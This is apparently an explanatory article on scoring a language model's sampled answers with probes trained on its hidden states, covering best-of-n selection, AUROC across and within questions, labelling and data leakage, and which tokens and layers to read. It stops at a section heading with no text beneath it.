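# Choosing among a language model's sampled answers with probes on its hidden states

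## Sampling several answers and scoring them from the model's activations

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it draws one of them. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers on different runs, and often some are right and others wrong. A user can ask several times and keep the best answer, if there is a way to identify it.

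A probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers the model computed while processing an answer and estimates how likely that answer is to be correct. Researchers need access to those numbers, so they work with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They mostly use small ones, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters.

### Five answers to one question

A setting called temperature controls how randomly each token is chosen. If the network gives token i a raw score z_i, the token's probability at temperature T is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens. At T = 1, the probabilities are the ones the model learned in training. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the top one, which is called greedy decoding. This gives the same answer every time, so getting varied answers requires a temperature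 above zero.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model is asked who the third president of the United States was. The five sampled answers are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again, and George Washington. These answers are the candidate pool, so N = 5. Jefferson is correct, so an answer picked at random from the pool has a two in five chance of being right.

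Pass@N is the share of questions for which at least one of N samples is correct. The presidents question counts as a success for pass@5 because Jefferson is in the pool. No method that only picks from the pool can do better than pass@N, since it cannot return an answer that was not sampled. If the model gets a question right one time in ten, five independent samples have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including a correct answer. The other 59% of pools contain only wrong answers, so the choice makes no difference.

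Best-of-n means sampling N answers, scoring each, and returning the one with the highest score. What remains is to find a good score.

### From a hidden state to a score

A language model consists of layers stacked on one another. For each token, every layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it to the next layer. That vector is the hidden state of that layer at that token. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, worked with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. An answer of 100 tokens therefore leaves behind 3,200 hidden states. The simplest probe uses one of them, for instance the one that a middle layer computes at the answer's last token. Its formula is

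score = sigmoid(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a vector of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To train the probe, a researcher collects answers already marked right or wrong and adjusts w and b until right answers score near 1 and wrong ones near 0. The language model itself stays frozen, meaning that its own parameters do not change. For Llama 2 7B, that leaves 4,097 numbers to fit.

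Suppose a trained probe gives Monroe 0.31, Jefferson 0.74, Adams 0.42 and Washington 0.12. Best-of-n returns Jefferson. Both copies of Jefferson get the same score because their text is identical, and a hidden state depends only on the text the network has processed. The score therefore doesn't reflect how often an answer was sampled. With longer answers, such as worked solutions to a maths problem, two samples can reach the same result in different words, in which case their scores differ.

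Only w · h determines which answer is chosen, because the sigmoid never changes the order of two scores and b adds the same amount for every candidate. Anything in the hidden states that all candidates share also has no effect on the choice. For example, if part of each vector reflects only how hard the question is, that part raises or lowers all five scores together.

### Across questions and within one question

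Researchers usually report how well a probe separates right answers from wrong ones as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe whose estimates are all far too high can still have an excellent AUROC.

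Across-question AUROC compares right and wrong answers pooled from all questions, while within-question AUROC compares only answers to the same question. The within-question measure is the relevant one for selection, and the two can differ widely. Suppose an easy question has nine right answers out of ten, a hard one has one right answer out of ten, and a probe scores every answer to the easy question 0.9 and every answer to the hard one 0.1. Of the 100 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the probe orders 81 correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong, so its across-question AUROC is 0.90, counting ties as half. Its within-question AUROC is 0.50, so using it to select an answer is no better than choosing at random.

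Kadavath and colleagues trained a classifier that takes only the question and estimates the chance that the model will answer it correctly. With their 52-billion-parameter model, it reached an AUROC of 0.864 at separating trivia questions the model mostly got right from those it mostly got wrong. The classifier is useful for deciding when to trust the model at all, but it can't help choose among sampled answers because it would give every answer to the same question the same score.

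*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures the within-question ability directly, as the share of correct-incorrect pairs that a score puts in the right order. This is nearly the within-question AUROC, except that ties count as zero. The presidents example has six such pairs, two Jeffersons against three wrong names, and the scores above order all six correctly. If John Adams's score rose from 0.42 to 0.80, four of the six pairs would still be in order. That share, 0.67, is above chance, but the returned answer would be wrong, because best-of-n uses only the top score and a single overrated candidate can take it.

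### Other ways of choosing

A reward model is a separate model, usually a fine-tuned language model, that reads an answer as text and scores it. Majority voting, or self-consistency, returns the most common final answer in the pool, which here is Jefferson with two votes. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to the word "True" when asked whether a given answer is correct. Verbalized confidence is the confidence that the model states in words or numbers, such as "80%". Surface features, such as an answer's length or the probabilities of its tokens, don't require hidden states, so a probe must outperform them to justify using hidden states.

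The obvious attraction of a probe is its small size. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares a scorer of between 180,000 and 300,000 parameters with six open reward models of roughly 7 to 13 billion. The scorer can be this small, even though it reads every layer at every token, because the language model has already done most of the computing by the time the answer is finished.

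### Origins, 2021 to 2023

Researchers used trained scorers to choose among samples before they used hidden states to do so. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, fine-tuned GPT-3 models on GSM8K, their new set of 8,500 grade-school maths problems. They then drew 100 solutions to each training problem at temperature 0.7, marked each by its final answer alone, and trained a second language model, the verifier, to predict the mark. For each new problem, they drew 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier ranked highest. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one. Accuracy began to fall when they drew more than 400 solutions per problem, and Cobbe and colleagues suspected that a larger search turns up more wrong solutions that the verifier ranks highly. *V-STaR*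 (2024) classes this verifier as an outcome-supervised reward model, which seems right, since it reads text and by default was as large as the model it judged.

Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, introduced P(True) while studying how far a model can judge its own answers. P(True) improved on short-answer tasks when the prompt also listed several of the model's other samples, as with the five presidents. Their question-only classifier was a small extra output, or head, on the language model, which they trained on 30 sampled answers per question. They fine-tuned the whole model along with the head, so, unlike with a probe, its success cannot show what was in the hidden states beforehand. They also tried having the model state its confidence as a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments and continued with the head.

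Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, kept the model frozen and did without correctness labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-no question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No". It removes the average difference between the "Yes" and the "No" hidden states, then applies the sigmoid formula to each, which gives two probabilities of truth, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimizes

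(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second rules out the trivial solution of 0.5 for both. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs after a correction for bias towards one label. Logistic regression, which fits the same kind of formula using labels, reached 83.7%.

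Burns and colleagues also tested misleading prompts, which put wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed above 82%. Such prompts did not mislead most of the models they tried, so this contrast comes largely from one model. The loss also does not determine which end of the scale means "true", and the reported accuracies use whichever reading scores higher. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) relays a deeper objection from 2023 work that the most prominent feature left after the averaging step need not be knowledge, because other properties can also flip between the two statements.

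Azaria and Mitchell wrote 6,084 statements on six topics, labeled true or false, and ran each through a frozen model. They then trained a network with three small hidden layers to predict the labels from the model's hidden states. Each test used a topic absent from training. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b, an older model from Facebook, and 83% for Llama 2 7B; guessing gives 50%. These figures are for the best of five layers, so they slightly overstate the method's accuracy. Asking OPT whether each statement was true, with a few solved examples in the prompt, gave about 54%.

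The probability a model assigns to a sentence is a poor guide to its truth. OPT assigned "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times that of a true but longer sentence about water being essential, but the classifier scored the false sentence 0.03 and the true one 0.90.

The classifier was less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT had generated, scoring between 56% and 64% depending on the layer. This was partly because the threshold of 0.5 was poorly suited to these sentences. The classifier scored about 70% of them above it, and adjusting the threshold using held-out sentences raised the best layer's accuracy to 71%. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it doesn't use a threshold. The AUROC on the same sentences was as high as 0.76, but it was computed by comparing unrelated sentences, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would rank answers to the same question.

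*Truth is Universal* (2024) reports a more serious problem found in later tests. The classifier was trained only on affirmative statements, and it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in such statements but not in other kinds. *LUMOS* (2026) still uses the same design for multiple-choice questions. It scores the question together with each of the four options and picks the option with the highest score, which amounts to best-of-n with candidates that are supplied instead of sampled.

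### Two questions about the probe

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) used a probe on a frozen model to choose among that model's own free-form answers, which none of these four early works had done. They trained a linear probe to detect errors, sampled 30 answers per question, and used the probe to select one. For Mistral-7b-instruct, this improved accuracy on all three tasks they tried (trivia, pronoun resolution and maths). They explicitly offered the procedure as a diagnostic tool, not as a remedy for errors. A year later, Guo and colleagues presented much the same procedure as a replacement for reward models that needs little compute.

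People who want better answers need to know how much of the gap between a random pick and the pass@N ceiling the probe closes, and whether majority voting or a reward model would close more of it on the same pool of answers.

Researchers who want to understand the model need to know what a probe's success shows about it. Gekhman and colleagues use the term "hidden knowledge" for cases where a probe picks out the right answer and every score based on the model's observable outputs ranks the answers less accurately. But a probe may succeed just by tracking a superficial feature such as answer length. It may also be tracking model belief, meaning what the model internally treats as true, which can be false.

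## Collecting and labelling the training answers

Researchers usually train a probe on answers sampled from the same model that the probe will read. They label each answer against a reference answer, save the hidden states, and divide the questions into a training set and a test set. A mistake at any of these steps can make a probe seem better than it is.

### Sampling from the model itself

*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) trained a small scorer on the hidden states of four open-weight Qwen3 models, ranging from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model generated 64 solutions to each training problem at temperature 0.7, and 8 to each test problem. The 500 training problems from GSM8K alone yielded 32,000 solutions per model. Sampling from the model itself lets the scorer train on the kind of mistakes it will later have to detect.

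The choice of questions affects how hard the answers are to label. For example, if a question asks where someone was born, a city and a country can both be right. Gekhman and colleagues kept only four kinds of question, which ask for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. These questions have one clear answer that is hard to guess. They left out questions about capital cities, which are easier to guess because there are only about 200 capitals.

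### Labelling by rule and by judge

The simplest rule is exact match, which accepts an answer only if its text is identical to the reference. It never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects right answers that are worded differently, such as "NYC" for "New York City". Gekhman and colleagues estimated that exact match finds only 19% to 40% of the right answers in their data, depending on the kind of question. The rule's accuracy was still above 98%, because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1.

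They therefore used a language model as a judge, Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, which is larger than the models under study and from a different family. Simple grading instructions did not work well enough, so they wrote a decision procedure into the prompt. For a question about a spouse, the judge checks that the reference answer names a person, then that the proposed answer does, then whether the two are the same person. It double-checks any verdict that they differ. If the judge returned an error for any answer, they dropped the whole question, since removing single answers could have distorted the pool.

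To test the judge, they graded 1,080 of its verdicts by hand, half of them acceptances and half rejections. For the spouse questions, 129 of the 135 accepted answers were right, and none of the 135 rejected ones were. Scaled up to the full data, these results imply that the judge accepts 100% of the right answers, and that 91% to 100% of the answers it accepts are right. The 100% figure is uncertain because the judge rejected 311,324 answers to spouse questions, and only 135 of them were checked. If 2% of the rejected answers were right, which finding none in 135 doesn't quite rule out, the judge would have missed more right answers than it found. A rate that high is unlikely, though, because most wrong answers simply name somebody else.

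Rules work better for maths, where a program can check whether two expressions are equal. Li and Zhu use a program that looks first for a boxed result, then for phrases such as "the answer is". If it finds neither, it takes the last number in the solution. A solution is labelled right if this result matches the reference. All other solutions go to a language-model judge, which is given the problem, the solution and the reference. Out of about 255,000 solutions, the judge changed 7,788 labels (3.1%), 7,650 of them from wrong to right. Li and Zhu do not explain the other 138, which changed from right to wrong even though a match in the first stage is supposed to be final. The labels depend only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning is also labelled right.

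These counts show that a rule's errors nearly all go in one direction and depend on wording. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports similar mistakes in its labels, which were wrong for some yes-or-no questions that the model had answered with "true" or "false". A probe trained on such labels can improve its score by learning which wording the rule accepts.

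A limit on answer length can cause many more labelling errors. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a single-author preprint, studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of all its answers to 600 GSM8K problems counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, the figure was 94.2%, but only among answers in which the labelling program could find a final answer. Kirin also counted the errors directly and found that the procedure with the 224-token limit had labelled 747 of 2,400 answers wrong when they were right. Adding these to the 60.6% gives about 92% of all answers, provided that few errors went the other way.

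A probe trained on the labels from the shorter limit could do well just by spotting solutions that run long. Unfinished answers also make selection look easier than it is. One of Kirin's tests used logic puzzles with four samples each and counted unparseable answers (those without a readable final answer) as wrong. Of the 39 questions with both right and wrong answers, 26 had only right answers among the parseable ones, so picking any parseable answer was enough. For another test, Kirin resampled until each question had four parseable answers, without checking whether they were right.

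### Saving the hidden states

Saving the hidden states during generation needs no extra run of the model, but it can take a lot of storage. For Llama 2 7B, the 3,200 hidden states of a 100-token answer take up 26 MB at two bytes per number, so 32,000 such answers would fill about 840 GB. Li and Zhu save only one layer's hidden states at the ends of reasoning steps, with at most 100 per solution, so 32,000 solutions from the smallest Qwen3, whose hidden states have 2,048 numbers each, take up at most 13 GB. Li and Zhu can then train any number of scorers without running the language model again.

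Researchers can also collect the hidden states after generation, by running the finished text through the frozen model again. Gekhman and colleagues do this, which lets them score a reference answer that the model never produced. The input must match what the model would have processed while writing, including the invisible markers that separate the parts of a conversation. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a pipeline that inserted the start-of-text marker twice for Mistral-7B-Instruct. With the duplicate marker, the probe's AUROC was 0.534, about chance. Removing the duplicate changed the AUROC and the choice of layer.

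When researchers cut an answer short before feeding it to the model, the position of the cut must not depend on the label. To predict correctness before the answer appeared, Kirin cut each GSM8K solution at the phrase that introduces the final answer, or just before the reference number if that came earlier. If the reference is 18, a solution that works out 18 is cut just before that number, while one that works out 24 continues to the final-answer phrase. A probe can then use how the text ends to help predict the label, without relying on the reasoning. In this test the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.745 and three simple length measures had 0.687, but neither figure is reliable. Kirin's later tests cut every answer after the same number of tokens, chosen without looking at the labels.

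### Splitting by question

To prevent leakage, Li and Zhu put all the answers to a question on the same side of the train-test split. Sixty-four answers to one question tend to repeat the same few results, so a probe trained on some of them can memorize which result is right and use that to classify the test answers.

Different questions can also depend on the same fact. If Ann and Ben are married, someone who has learned the answer to "Who is Ann married to?" can also answer "Who is Ben married to?" Gekhman and colleagues therefore made sure that no subject of a spouse question in training was the answer to one in the test, and that no answer in training was a subject in the test.

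Kirin's earlier paper, *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), shows how much leakage can inflate accuracy. Its probe predicted which of two replies people preferred. The data contained each pair twice, once as the difference between the replies' hidden states and once as the same difference with the sign reversed. The probe's formula guaranteed that if the probe got one version right, it also got the other right. With a random split, many pairs had one version in the training set and the other in the held-out set, and accuracy was 84.5%. When Kirin kept both versions of each pair in the same set, accuracy fell to 61.5%.

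Leakage can also make a probe look worse than it is, so accuracy far below chance is a good reason to check the split. Another probe in the same paper scored one reply at a time. The replies came in pairs that shared a conversation but had opposite labels, and 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training set. The probe therefore tended to give a test reply its partner's label, and its accuracy was 21.75%, where guessing would give 50%. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* found the same pattern in another set of paired examples. Accuracy was 24.4% when the split separated pairs and 56% when it kept them together.

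Some leaks between training and test data are harder to notice. Kirin trained a probe on data from five subject areas to pick the best of several candidate answers. In the maths data, 195 items shared identification numbers with other items, so splitting by number did not separate them properly. The probe picked a best answer 66.9% of the time on that split and 62.7% of the time on a split without those items.

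### Questions with both right and wrong answers

A probe can learn to rank answers from a question only if the sampled answers include at least one right answer and one wrong one. Li and Zhu train with a ranking loss, which compares each right solution with each wrong solution to the same problem. They leave out problems whose 64 solutions are all right or all wrong, because there is nothing to compare. Within-question AUROC is undefined for such problems, so that part of the test excludes them too.

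Drawing more samples makes more questions usable, because more of them get both right and wrong answers. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, eight independent samples are all right in 66% of cases, but 64 samples are all right in only 4%. With few samples, most questions can be unusable. Kirin drew four samples for each of 1,164 logic questions from Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a sibling of Ouro-RLTT. Fewer than half of the samples stated a final answer, and 89% of those that did were right. Only 74 questions had both a right and a wrong answer.

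A probe that compares two answers may also learn to prefer whichever comes first. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* describes a scorer that was right on 94.9% of pairs when the preferred reply came first and on 19.2% when it came second. The average is 57%, not much better than guessing. The original test didn't reveal this because it always put the preferred reply first. The cause was a constant in the score that favoured the first position. Possible remedies are to test each pair in both orders, or to score a pair as w · (h_A − h_B) with no constant term, so that swapping the answers only reverses the sign. A probe that scores each answer separately doesn't have this problem.

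### Knowledge-aware probing

Gekhman and colleagues build their training pairs differently, using a method they call knowledge-aware probing. They have the model answer each question by greedy decoding and keep only the questions where this answer exactly matches the reference. The greedy answer becomes the correct answer in the pair. To find a wrong one, they sample 200 more answers at temperature 2, label them with the judge, and pick a wrong answer at random. If there are none, they drop the question. They filter by the greedy answer because a probe can learn to tell right from wrong answers to a question only if the model's hidden states contain that information. They take a correct greedy answer as a sign that the model encodes the fact.

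Other researchers often pair the reference answer with an invented wrong one. The model would rarely produce the invented answer, so the probe may learn how likely the model is to produce an answer instead of whether the answer is correct. Orgad and colleagues took another common approach, labelling whatever the model generates. The right answers come mostly from questions the model can answer, and the wrong ones from questions it can't. A probe can separate the two groups by detecting whether the model can answer the question at all, which doesn't help to choose among answers to the same question. Knowledge-aware probing avoids this by including wrong answers to questions that the model can probably answer.

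Gekhman and colleagues raise these as possible risks but did not test whether they arise in their data. Their method does not fully remove the link with probability either. The right answer in each pair comes from greedy decoding, which picks the most likely tokens, and the wrong one is sampled at a temperature of 2, which makes unlikely tokens more common. The right answer will therefore usually be the more probable one. Their probe ranked test answers better than the model's probabilities did, so it must have learned something besides probability. The training questions also differ from most of the test questions, because greedy decoding answered all the training questions correctly but only about 21% of the test questions.

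Li and Zhu's pairs address the same issue without this restriction. Both solutions in a pair are for the same problem, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether the model can generally solve it. Both are also sampled at the same temperature, which should weaken the link with probability. Neither paper compares the two ways of building pairs, so it is unclear which gives the better probe.

### How many questions a probe needs

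For the smallest Qwen3 model, Li and Zhu found that increasing the training set from 25 to 500 GSM8K problems raised best-of-8 accuracy from 83.4% to 86.2% and within-question AUROC from 0.612 to 0.716. The best surface feature they tried reached 83.2% accuracy without training, so the probe trained on 25 problems was only 0.2 percentage points better.

Harder problems seem to require more data. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, going from 10 to 125 training problems raised accuracy from 75.5% to 77.8% and within-question AUROC from 0.528 to 0.596. Even with 125 training problems, the scorer ranked solutions slightly worse than it did on GSM8K with 25.

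Gekhman and colleagues found that 1,000 training questions worked nearly as well as 2,000. With one pair of answers per question, 1,000 questions give 2,000 labelled answers. Li and Zhu would get that many from about 31 problems. The two results are hard to compare because Li and Zhu's scorer has about 2 million parameters and scores long solutions, while Gekhman and colleagues fit a linear probe to short factual answers. Answers to the same question often repeat one another, so new questions probably help more than extra answers to old ones, but neither paper varies the number of questions and the number of answers per question separately.

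## Which layers and tokens to read

A linear probe usually reads only one of the thousands of hidden states that the model computes for an answer, so the researcher has to pick a token and a layer. The token may be the last one of the prompt, the last one the model generates, one that spells out the answer, or the end of a reasoning step. The researcher can also average over all the tokens. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes the last token and the average over the response as the two common choices.

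### States that every candidate shares

A hidden state depends only on the text up to its own token, so all the candidate answers to a question have the same hidden state at the last token of the prompt. A probe that reads that state can't choose among the candidates, and its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5.

Candidate answers also have identical hidden states at each token until their wording differs. For example, "Thomas Jefferson" and "Thomas Edison" have the same hidden states at "Thomas". A probe can distinguish two answers only at or after the first token where they differ.

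The usual tests don't reveal this problem. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Orgad and colleagues found that a probe on Mistral-7b-instruct had an AUROC of 0.76 at the last prompt token and 0.71 at the last generated token. They had one answer per question, so these figures measure how well the probe separates right from wrong answers across different questions. The last prompt token is useless for choosing among answers to the same question, but it scored higher here, probably because the state there reflects whether the model can answer the question at all. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) finds a similar signal at the end of programming prompts, and most of it remains after controlling for prompt length.

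### The tokens that carry the answer

If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. Orgad and colleagues define such "exact answer tokens" as those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, ignoring whatever the model writes afterwards.

Orgad and colleagues released their study in 2024 and published it in 2025. They tested Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b, each with and without instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests), on ten datasets, including trivia, maths, film roles, pronoun resolution and film-review sentiment. The models used greedy decoding and could answer in any form. Most datasets had 10,000 training and 10,000 test questions, but Math had only about 2,000 and 650. For each token position, the researchers fitted a logistic regression and chose the layer using validation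 data.

The table gives the across-question AUROC that Orgad and colleagues report for the two instruction-tuned models. Winobias is a pronoun-resolution test.

| Token read | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, Math | Llama 3, TriviaQA | Llama 3, Winobias | Llama 3, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last of the prompt | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last generated | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
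| Second-to-last generated | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The size of the gain depends on the model. On TriviaQA, reading the answer instead of the last generated token raised AUROC by 0.14 for Mistral but by only 0.02 for Llama 3. The last exact answer token was better than the other three positions in 35 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, though sometimes by only 0.01. It tied with the best of them in two and was worse in three. The clearest exception was Mistral-7b without instruction tuning on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, where probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 on the last prompt token and 0.84 on the answer token.

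The last exact answer token also did better than the first, which makes sense because a first token like "Thomas" leaves the answer open. The token right after the answer did about as well as the last answer token, so a probe doesn't have to read the last answer token itself. Across the tokens, the signal is strong just after the prompt, weakens as the model writes, peaks at the answer, and rises again somewhat towards the end.

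All these figures compare answers across questions. When Orgad and colleagues used a probe to pick from 30 samples, they read only the last exact answer token, so there is no comparison of token positions for selection.

Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion with a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. They divided the text into the question, the answer and, in half of their tests, retrieved passages that help answer the question. The usable signal of correctness was concentrated in the answer, even when the passages were present. They also used one greedy answer per question.

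### Finding the answer tokens

Orgad and colleagues used rules to locate the answer when the set of possible answers was small. For open questions, they first searched the response for the reference answer. If it wasn't there, they asked Mistral-7b-Instruct to copy out the short answer, trying up to five times and checking that the copied text occurred in the response. They dropped questions where this failed, so that a failed extraction could not signal a wrong answer.

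This works for research, but someone choosing among answers to a new question has no reference answer to search for. They would need to run the extractor on every candidate, so a pool of 30 answers would take at least 30 extra calls to a language model. The calls are short, but they reduce the saving from using probes. Orgad and colleagues suggest training a smaller system for the job. They also had each model extract answers from its own output on 1,000 TriviaQA samples, which succeeded 95% to 99% of the time.

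The token's position may also leak the label, because the search finds mostly right answers while the extractor handles mostly wrong ones. If the extractor tends to copy a word more or less than the reference contains, the position depends slightly on whether the answer is right, and a probe could use that. The similar results at the next token suggest that the effect is small, but using the extractor on every answer would rule it out.

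### What the state at the answer draws on

A hidden state at the answer can contain information from the question, because a mechanism called attention lets each token draw on earlier ones. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, tested how much a probe depends on this information, using 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets. In the first test, they blocked attention to the question's key words, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", and checked whether the probe's classification of the answer changed. They called the cases where it changed question-anchored and the rest answer-anchored.

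Any set of cases could be divided this way, so the follow-up tests are more informative. Luo and colleagues replaced the question's subject with one from another question and, in a separate test, ran the answer alone through the model. In both tests, the probe's output shifted far more for the question-anchored cases. It stayed nearly the same for the answer-anchored cases, even without the question.

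This matters for selection because a score that doesn't depend on the question can't reflect whether the answer fits it. Such a score might still be lower for an implausible answer, but the score for "Jefferson" would be about the same whichever president the question was about. The answer-anchored cases were more common for obscure subjects, where the models' answers were less accurate and a good choice among samples would be especially useful. Luo and colleagues did not test selection, though, so how much this would worsen it is unknown.

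### Ends of reasoning steps

An error in any intermediate result or in the final answer can make a worked solution wrong, so Li and Zhu read a hidden state at the end of each reasoning step. Their program treats a blank line, a full stop followed by a line break, or a colon followed by a blank line as a boundary between steps. It takes the hidden states of the token just before each boundary and of the final token, and passes them in sequence to the scorer.

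On GSM8K with the smallest Qwen3 model, a probe on the last layer had a within-question AUROC of 0.691 when it read only the final state and 0.714 when it read the states at the ends of all the steps. Joining the states of the top four layers into one longer vector raised these to 0.715 and 0.724. Best-of-8 accuracy rose from 86.1% with the final state of the last layer to 86.9% with all the step ends and four layers. That is a difference of about six of the 819 test problems, and the standard deviation between training runs was between 0.35 and 1.08 percentage points. The extra states seem to improve the ranking a little, but most of the useful information was already in the final one.

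Averaging over every token avoids the need to find boundaries, but a three-token name in a 100-token answer then contributes only 3% of the average. Later tokens can carry some information about the name, but the probe can't give the important tokens more weight. *ReLope* (2026), which predicts correctness for models that take images as well as text, starts from something close to a plain average and learns which tokens to emphasize. Guo and colleagues' scorer also learns a weight for each token.

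### One layer or several

Orgad and colleagues usually found the best results in the middle to later layers. Liu and colleagues chose layer 17 of Qwen3.5-9B on validation data. Li and Zhu tested different layers of all four Qwen3 models on GSM8K and found useful information in many layers, with the upper ones generally giving the best results. The last layer was competitive but not always the best. Li and Zhu suggest this is because predicting the next token shapes the last layer most directly, while the layers just below it may retain more about the reasoning. They still use the last layer by default because it works consistently and avoids the need to choose a layer for each model and dataset.

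A probe can read several layers at once, but it then has more parameters to fit. Kirin averages the hidden states over tokens, then joins three layers from each of the looped model's four passes, which gives 24,576 numbers per answer. He compresses these before fitting the probe, because with a few hundred training questions it could otherwise fit chance patterns in the data.

In *InternalInspector I2*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2024) read all 32 layers of Llama 2 7B at one token, along with the separate outputs of each layer's two components, for a total of 393,216 numbers. On TriviaQA, one version of their classifier judged correctness with 75.1% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for Azaria and Mitchell's method, which reads one layer. But accuracy fell to 62.7% when they removed a training loss that pushes right and wrong cases apart, so most of the improvement came from how they trained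 the classifier. They describe the token as the last one of the input. If that means the prompt, their classifier couldn't choose among answers to the same question.

Other signals from inside the model seem to add little to a good single layer. Liu and colleagues combined the hidden states with token probabilities, attention patterns and measures of how much each layer contributes. Without retrieved passages, this raised AUROC from 0.834 to 0.839 on the kinds of questions used in training, and by 0.007 to 0.019 on three other datasets.

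### Models that deliberate first

Some models write a long deliberation before their final answer, with a marker between the two. Li and Zhu turned on Qwen3's optional deliberation and used MATH-500 to compare a scorer that reads the end of every step in the text with one that reads only the step ends after the marker.

| Model | Text read | Best-of-8 accuracy | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
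| Qwen3-1.7B | Everything | 82.0% | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | After deliberation only | 83.7% | 0.736 |
| Qwen3-4B | Everything | 86.3% | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-4B | After deliberation only | 87.0% | 0.884 |

Li and Zhu's explanation is that the model may follow a wrong idea, become uncertain or detect an error while reasoning, and then correct itself. A hidden state taken partway through reflects the reasoning at that point, which may have little to do with the final answer. The model writes the text after the marker once the corrections are over.

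That is plausible, but there may be a simpler explanation. The scorer averages over all the steps it reads, and a long deliberation can have far more steps than the answer, so the states near the answer may have little effect on the average even if the earlier ones aren't misleading. Reading only the last few steps of the deliberation, or a random handful, would help distinguish the two explanations.

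The large rise in AUROC for Qwen3-4B brought only 0.7 points of accuracy. AUROC covers only problems with both right and wrong samples, and a model this accurate probably has few of those. The averages and their spreads appear to come from three training runs on 100 problems. If so, the accuracy gain amounts to two more right answers across all three runs, and the AUROC of 0.884 may be based on a small number of problems. Li and Zhu also note that they tested only two model sizes on one benchmark. Still, both models improved on both measures, and reading less text takes less compute, so there is little reason to include the deliberation by default.

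### Short answers, long reasoning and code

For short factual answers, the last token of the answer is the best-supported choice, and the easiest way to find it is to have the response end there. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) does this by prompting for only an actor's name, or for reasoning that ends with a number. It then strips the end-of-text marker and any final full stop, so the last token belongs to the answer. This method needs no extractor, but it fails when a response continues past the answer.

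For long reasoning, the final state is a sensible starting point. It takes far less storage than the states at the end of each step, and on GSM8K it was nearly as accurate. Storing the step-end states may be worthwhile if ranking quality matters more than saving space, or if the scorer must also judge unfinished solutions.

Code has no short span that contains the answer, because a mistake in any line can make a program fail. Klassert's master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), compared probes on single tokens with classifiers that read a sequence of hidden states and with rules that pick out informative tokens. The labels came from running each program's tests. Single-token probes did best, with an AUROC of up to 0.90 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The more elaborate methods gave no consistent gain.

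*Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (2025) instead selects tokens and layers for each program, and reports that the most informative ones vary with the model and the program. It chooses from states collected at boundaries in the code and at evenly spaced layers. Klassert's results are a good reason to try a single late token first, since the model has processed the whole program by then. But the 0.90 was measured across questions, so it may partly reflect how hard each problem is.

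## Fitting the classifier

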